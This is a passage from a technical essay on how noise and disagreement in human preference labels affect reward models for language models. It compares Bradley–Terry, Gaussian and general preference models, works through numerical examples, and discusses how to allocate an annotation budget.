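*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* assumes a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, on the reasoning that people make errors at a constant rate, which does not fall to zero however large the difference in reward. This limits the loss on any one answer to −ln 0.05 = 3.0 and reduces the gradient from a careless answer at 6σ from 1.2 to about 0.02. The same correction works with the Gaussian curve, so careless labels are not a strong reason to prefer the logistic one.

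The assumed rate of random answers has to be roughly right. Suppose someone is never careless and chooses a over b 76 per cent of the time. A Gaussian model with an assumed rate of 10 per cent would estimate the gap at 1.13σ instead of 1.00σ, and would estimate an infinite gap for any pair where one option wins more than 95 per cent of the time. We can measure the rate by including some pairs with an obvious answer. If annotators get 10 out of 200 such pairs wrong, the estimated share of random answers is 10 per cent, with a standard error of about 3 points.

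### When the learned order matches average utility

Careless answers are a mild problem because they carry no information about the responses. But errors that depend on who is answering, or on what they were asked to judge, can change which responses get higher rewards.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects annotators' answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the annotator's mood or the labelling instructions. Independent Gaussian noise in each option's observed utility is a special case.

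They prove that, with unlimited answers about randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability of beating the other options. At the best fit (ignoring regularisation), each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number:

sum over c of 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(c)))) = sum over c of P(a ≻ c).

The left side increases with r(a), so an option with more wins must have a higher reward.

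If the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every option, the learned order matches the order of average utilities, given a mild condition that Gaussian noise satisfies. Independent Gaussian noise with a common σ therefore does not change this order, even though the Bradley–Terry model assumes the wrong curve for the choice probabilities.

When some options are judged with more noise than others, the Bradley–Terry model can fail to rank them by utility. Suppose flat x has a utility of 1.1, but people see it only in a blurred photograph, so their errors have a standard deviation of 3. Flats y and z have utilities of 1 and 0, and errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then x beats y with probability 0.51 and z with probability 0.64, while y beats z almost every time. If each pair is compared equally often, x wins 58 per cent of its comparisons and y wins 74 per cent.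 The Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks y first, although x has the higher utility and wins more than half of its comparisons with y.

Differences between annotators can have a larger effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of the annotators have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20 per cent have low incomes and gain 10. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. The table shows how often annotators prefer the response that mentions it if their utilities also have independent Gaussian noise with the same σ.

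| σ | High-income annotators | Low-income annotators | All annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.54 |

The reward model learns to leave the grant out when there is little noise, and to mention it when σ is above about 2.2. Without noise, each answer counts the same however much the annotator cares. When σ is large compared with the utility gaps, Φ is nearly a straight line over their range, so a gap ten times as large shifts the choice probability almost ten times as much, and the pooled answers reflect average utility. This requires σ to be the same in both groups, and it takes several hundred answers to tell 0.54 from an even split.

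Without noise, 20 per cent of the answers favour mentioning the grant whether low-income students gain 10 from it or only 2, but mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2 in the first case and lowers it by 0.4 in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm that sees only such comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities.

Average utility is also a debatable target. They warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count can reward dishonesty. An annotator who wants her favourite response to win can vote against its closest rival in every comparison, even when she prefers the rival.

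### Recovering the order alone

For some uses, a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. If we sample 500 responses and keep the one with the highest reward, applying any increasing function to the rewards doesn't change which response we keep. Sun, Shen and Ton argue that the goal of reward modeling should therefore be what they call order consistency, and that the Bradley–Terry model is only one way to achieve it.

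Some analyses assume that the probability of a correct label is some increasing function of the utility gap and never falls below one half. The Gaussian and logistic curves both satisfy this assumption. If the probability is above one half whenever two utilities differ, the majority answer is correct for every such pair, so a flexible enough model with unlimited data can recover the order of the utilities without knowing the curve.

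Their formal guarantee for models that agree imperfectly with the labels applies less widely, because it requires the model to agree with more than 85 per cent of them. In the running example, even a model that always followed the true order would agree with only 81 per cent of the labels, averaged over the three pairs.

One proposed alternative to Bradley–Terry is to train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without showing it the opponent. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the reward. If opponents are chosen at random, this reward directly estimates a transformed Borda count, so unequal noise and differences between annotators should affect it much as they affect Bradley–Terry.

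An experiment compared Bradley–Terry with a classifier in more than 12,000 runs with six base language models. Existing reward models served as annotators, with simulated errors in 5 to 38 per cent of labels. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10 per cent of labels were wrong, but its performance declined more than the classifier's as errors increased. The simulated errors followed the logistic curve that Bradley–Terry assumes, so a wrong curve can't explain why it fell behind. The experiment included no lasting differences between annotators, so its results give little indication of how either method would perform with them.

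Some uses of a reward depend on the sizes of the gaps between rewards as well as their order. In RLHF, developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. Doubling every reward leaves the order unchanged but halves the penalty's weight relative to the reward, which affects the result.

### Giving each response its own variance

If noise differs between responses, we can try to estimate it. A Gaussian reward model gives each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, with

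P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (r(x) − r(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²) ).

This is Thurstone's Case III, with a neural network to calculate r and s from the text.

Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted such a model to a data set in which some annotators had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They estimated that the text could explain 0.89 of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower share for the combined data revealed the mixture without labels for the two tasks.

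They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25.1 per cent of the prompts. The Gaussian model did worse, at 30.5 per cent, when they compared mean rewards. When they instead compared a low quantile, roughly r − 2.33s, the rate fell to 20.3 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.4 to 66.4 per cent. The benefit came from penalising responses with a high variance, because the two sets of labels disagreed on responses that were harmful but helpful.

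More recent work has compared Gaussian and Bradley–Terry models on RewardBench, a standard test of how often a reward model picks the better response.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) averages the logistic curve over Gaussian rewards and, during reinforcement learning, penalizes responses whose reward distribution overlaps heavily with those of others. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests a plain Gaussian model and one with extra "anchor" labels, which record whether each response is above each of two quality thresholds, one low and one high.

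| Study and training data | Bradley–Terry | Gaussian | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Cheng and colleagues, four data sets | 82.9% | 84.2% | 84.8% (average of five Bradley–Terry models) |
| Fang and colleagues, MultiPref | 71.7% | 73.2% | 78.4–82.1% (Gaussian with anchors) |
| Fang and colleagues, HelpSteer3 | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.9–83.8% (Gaussian with anchors) |

Adding a variance alone therefore seems to improve accuracy little. On MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes instead of vote shares reached 75.9 per cent accuracy, higher than the plain Gaussian model.

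Fang and colleagues attribute the weak results to the arbitrary unit of the estimates. This can't be the whole explanation, because changing the unit doesn't change the order of the means or of quantiles such as r − 2.33s.

Sparse data may be the larger problem. Once we fix the zero point and the unit, n responses give us 2n − 2 unknown numbers but only n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Estimating the variances without using features of the text would require at least four responses to the same prompt and many human judgments of each pair.

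Most data sets contain only one answer per pair. *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026) notes that a single pair constrains only the sum of the two variances, and that a pair with equal means provides no first-order information about either variance. It adds a penalty to keep the model from attributing every wrong prediction to noise. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025), which ranks suggested queries in a chatbot, instead pulls every standard deviation towards 1.

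The anchors make it possible to determine both a response's mean reward r and the standard deviation s of the noise. Suppose the response exceeds a threshold of 0 with probability 0.84 and a threshold of 1 with probability 0.50. The first threshold is then about one standard deviation below the mean, and the second is at the mean. One unit of reward therefore equals one standard deviation, so s = 1 and r = 1.

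But the gains may come from the anchor labels, which Fang and colleagues took from an existing reward model or from strong language models acting as judges. Their Bradley–Terry baselines did not receive this extra information. Training a Bradley–Terry model on the same labels would show how much of the gain comes from the variance. The gains were also smaller and less consistent on PPE-P, their second benchmark. After training on MultiPref, plain Bradley–Terry scored 59.3 per cent on it, compared with 58.2 per cent for one of the anchored models.

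The learned variance is also easy to misread. Sun, Cheng and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels and found that their measure of uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell, as it should. But that measure depends on the gaps between means as well as the variances, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model would shrink its gaps in the same way.

A reward model's estimate can be uncertain because annotators disagree or because the model was trained on too few similar responses. *RewardUQ* (2026) treats disagreement as random noise in the labels, which the Bradley–Terry model already includes, and uses uncertainty in the reward itself to represent only lack of knowledge. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' model, the variance of the reward represents disagreement instead.

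### Noise that varies by annotator or topic

Another approach is to assume that some annotators are noisier than others. Many models do this with a rationality parameter β, which multiplies the reward gap and so works like 1/σ. In the running example, one answer about a and b from an annotator with σ = 0.5 should outweigh four opposing answers from annotators with σ = 2.

The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a single β per annotator stays the same in every context. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) make β a function of the annotator's characteristics, such as age or education. They estimate β together with one shared reward function, and fix the scale by including a known term in the formula for β.

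Their model allows β to be negative, for annotators who tend to choose the worse response. This is risky when people have different preferences. In the grant example, a shared reward of −1 for mentioning the grant would fit both groups perfectly, with β = 1 for high-income annotators and β = −10 for low-income ones. The model would then treat the students who most need the grant as unreliable or adversarial.

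Annotators' characteristics may not predict their noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that demographic, psychological and behavioural measures explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency in two data sets, PluriHarms and PRISM. In PluriHarms, inconsistency varied more between themes than between annotators. A noise level for each topic may therefore be more useful than one for each annotator, and removing a few supposedly bad annotators is unlikely to help much.

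If raters differ in taste, we need separate rewards instead of separate noise levels. *PEBS* (2026) argues that a pooled reward model fits an average rater who may not correspond to any real one. It estimates a calibration for each rater and shrinks it towards the group's, so that a rater with few answers stays close to the average. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives each user a Gaussian distribution over the reward gap in every comparison. Both methods require a record of who gave each answer, so they don't work on data sets that omit annotators' identities.

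### Dropping the single utility

Some researchers want to replace the single reward with a general preference model, which can represent cyclic preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes one for language models. Such a model gives no single score to maximise, so developers need a different training goal. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy (a way of choosing responses, possibly at random) that wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy.

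According to Sun, Shen and Ton, Rémi Munos and colleagues objected in 2023 that the Bradley–Terry model can't represent intransitive preferences and that maximising its score is not the same as maximising the chance of being preferred.

Condorcet's three annotators, whose majority preferences form a cycle, illustrate the first objection. Every option wins half of its comparisons, so Bradley–Terry gives all three the same reward. A language model trained on these rewards could then learn to always give *a*, although two-thirds of the annotators prefer *c* to *a*. The Nash solution gives each response a third of the time and never loses on average to any alternative. The improvement is modest, because on average the Nash solution only ties with always giving *a*.

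The flat with the blurred photograph illustrates the second objection. Bradley–Terry ranks y first, but x wins more than half of its comparisons with each of y and z, so the Nash solution is always to choose x.

Neither example shows that noise requires us to drop utilities. With Gaussian noise around fixed utilities, the option with the highest utility beats every other option in a majority of comparisons, so the Nash solution always chooses it. A Bradley–Terry model chooses the same option if the noise is independent and has the same variance for every option. A Gaussian model with correctly estimated variances does so even if the variances differ. Only reliable majority cycles require a more general model. Groups with divided opinions can produce such cycles, but the evidence for them in individual people is weak.

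A general preference model would not help the low-income students either. If σ = 1, then 61 per cent of annotators prefer the response that leaves out the grant, so the Nash solution leaves it out too.

### Repeats, new annotators and new pairs

A developer who can pay for a fixed number of answers can ask the same annotator about the same pair again, ask a different annotator about that pair, or ask about a new pair. The best choice depends on which errors each option averages out.

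| Source of error | Same annotator, same pair | New annotators, same pair | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip of attention | yes | yes | yes |
| One annotator's lasting taste or misreading | no | yes | only with new annotators |
| A false claim that fools everyone | no | no | yes, if the claim does not recur |
| A general liking for long responses | no | no | no |

No amount of data removes the last kind of error. If annotators shouldn't reward length, the developer has to change the instructions or adjust for length in the model.

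For training, new pairs are usually the best use of the money. Suppose we want to learn something that applies to all pairs, such as how much people value conciseness. For close options, we can treat each answer as a noisy measurement of the utility gap, with a lasting error of variance L that stays the same when we repeat the pair and a fresh error of variance F. With m answers per pair, the average for a pair has variance L + F/m. A budget of N answers covers N/m pairs, so the variance of the overall estimate is proportional to

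(L + F/m) / (N/m) = (mL + F) / N.

This is smallest when m = 1. Even if all the noise is fresh (L = 0), repeating a pair is only as good as asking about a new one.

Collecting several answers per pair makes more sense when new pairs are expensive, for example because an expert has to write them. If preparing a pair costs as much as c answers, the best number of answers per pair is about √(cF/L). With c = 4, this is two when the lasting variance L equals F, but only about one when L is three-quarters of the total variance.

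These repeats should normally come from different people. An annotator's lasting errors count towards L if she answers again, but towards F if someone else does. Asking the same person twice is mainly useful for measuring how often she agrees with herself, and a small sample of pairs is enough for that.

Label errors in test data lower the measured accuracy of a good reward model, so each test pair may need several labels. If every pair has a utility gap of one σ and a single label, a perfect model would score 76 per cent. If each label is instead the majority vote of five annotators whose errors are independent, it would score 91 per cent.

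But single labels are better for comparing two models when the total number of labels is fixed. If one model is truly 5 points more accurate than the other, the measured difference is 2.6 points with single labels and 4.1 points with majority votes of five. Majority votes make the difference 1.6 times as large, but they leave only a fifth as many test pairs, which makes the sampling error 2.2 times as large. Repeated labels are worthwhile when we need to know a model's absolute accuracy or the correct label for a particular pair.

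The choice of new pairs also matters. Suppose we want to estimate the rate at which utility rises with one feature of a response. We learn little from a pair with a utility gap of half a σ, because the answer is mostly noise, or from one with a gap of 6σ, because we can predict the answer. Under the Gaussian curve, the most informative gap is about 2.2σ, where the better response wins 94 per cent of the time. A pair with a gap of 2σ gives about eight times as much information as one with a gap of half a σ.

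Two responses from the same language model to the same prompt may differ by less than that gap. Sun, Shen and Ton suggest comparing responses to *different* prompts, which tend to differ more in quality. In their simulations this improved the reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were alike. Comparing across prompts also puts their rewards on a common scale. However, the simulated annotators had a numerical score for every response. A person may find it much harder to say whether a good poem is better than a mediocre piece of code, and the extra noise could cancel the gain.

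Developers can also use the reward model to choose the pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made performance worse.
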